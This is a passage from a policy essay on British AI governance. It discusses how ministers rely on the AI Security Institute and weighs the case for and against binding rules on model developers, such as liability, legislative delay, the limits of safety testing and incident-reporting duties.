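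The division of work between scientists and politicians also contributed, though less visibly. Because AISI does not recommend policy, ministers never had to explain why they had rejected a call for legislation in its published findings. They could also point to AISI when people asked what they were doing. When an MP asked in May 2026 how the government was making sure that companies developed AI responsibly, Narayan named AISI first. In the Lords that July, a peer complained that AISI could not compel companies to engage with it, and the minister replied that the government relied on its advice. AISI has given Britain far better evidence about AI than it had in 2023, but it has also made it easier for ministers to answer questions about law by describing research.

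### The case for regulating models directly

The government's own response in February 2024 contains the best argument for rules on developers. It describes an invented accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, that buys a recruitment tool. The tool discriminates against a well-qualified applicant because its maker built it on a foreign company's AI model that was trained on biased data. The accountancy firm would probably be liable under equality law, although it could not have found or fixed the fault. Rules that apply only to users of AI can therefore penalise the people with the least control over it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, similarly argued that such rules could put an undue burden on smaller companies.

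A second argument is that laws take a long time to pass. In 2024, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute estimated in PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks* that an AI law would take a year or more, and he warned against "waiting for companies to stop cooperating" before starting. In September 2026 a company left AISI out of testing a new model, and Britain had no law ready. If ministers legislate only after voluntary measures fail, they accept at least a year with neither working voluntary measures nor a law.

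### The case against

Opponents of early legislation argue that an AI system's danger depends mostly on how people use it, and that technical rules go out of date. Greg Clark, then chair of the Commons science committee, thought the European Union was legislating before it knew what legislation it needed. He told PoliticsHome that Britain should move faster if companies ignored the regulators or a gap appeared in the regulators' powers. The government in effect reported such a gap the same day, writing that many regulators "can struggle to enforce existing rules" against the developers of the most powerful models.

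The limits of testing are a more serious obstacle. Officials doubted in 2024 that anyone had techniques good enough to declare a system safe, and AISI's directors told Burnham much the same in November 2026. A law that made companies prove a model safe before release would either block every advanced model or let some through on weak evidence. Ministers may also fear that strict rules would lead American companies to keep their best models out of Britain. Officials were already worried in September that falling behind in access would harm the country's economy and security.

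Both objections are strong against a licence to develop or release models, but much weaker against a duty to report serious incidents or to give AISI access to models on sale in Britain, because neither duty requires anyone to decide what "safe" means. Other countries are moving in this direction too. A peer told the Lords in July that Australia would adopt mandatory standards for AI. On 9 October even the Trump administration's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which makes it harder to argue that Washington would see a British reporting rule as an attack on American companies.
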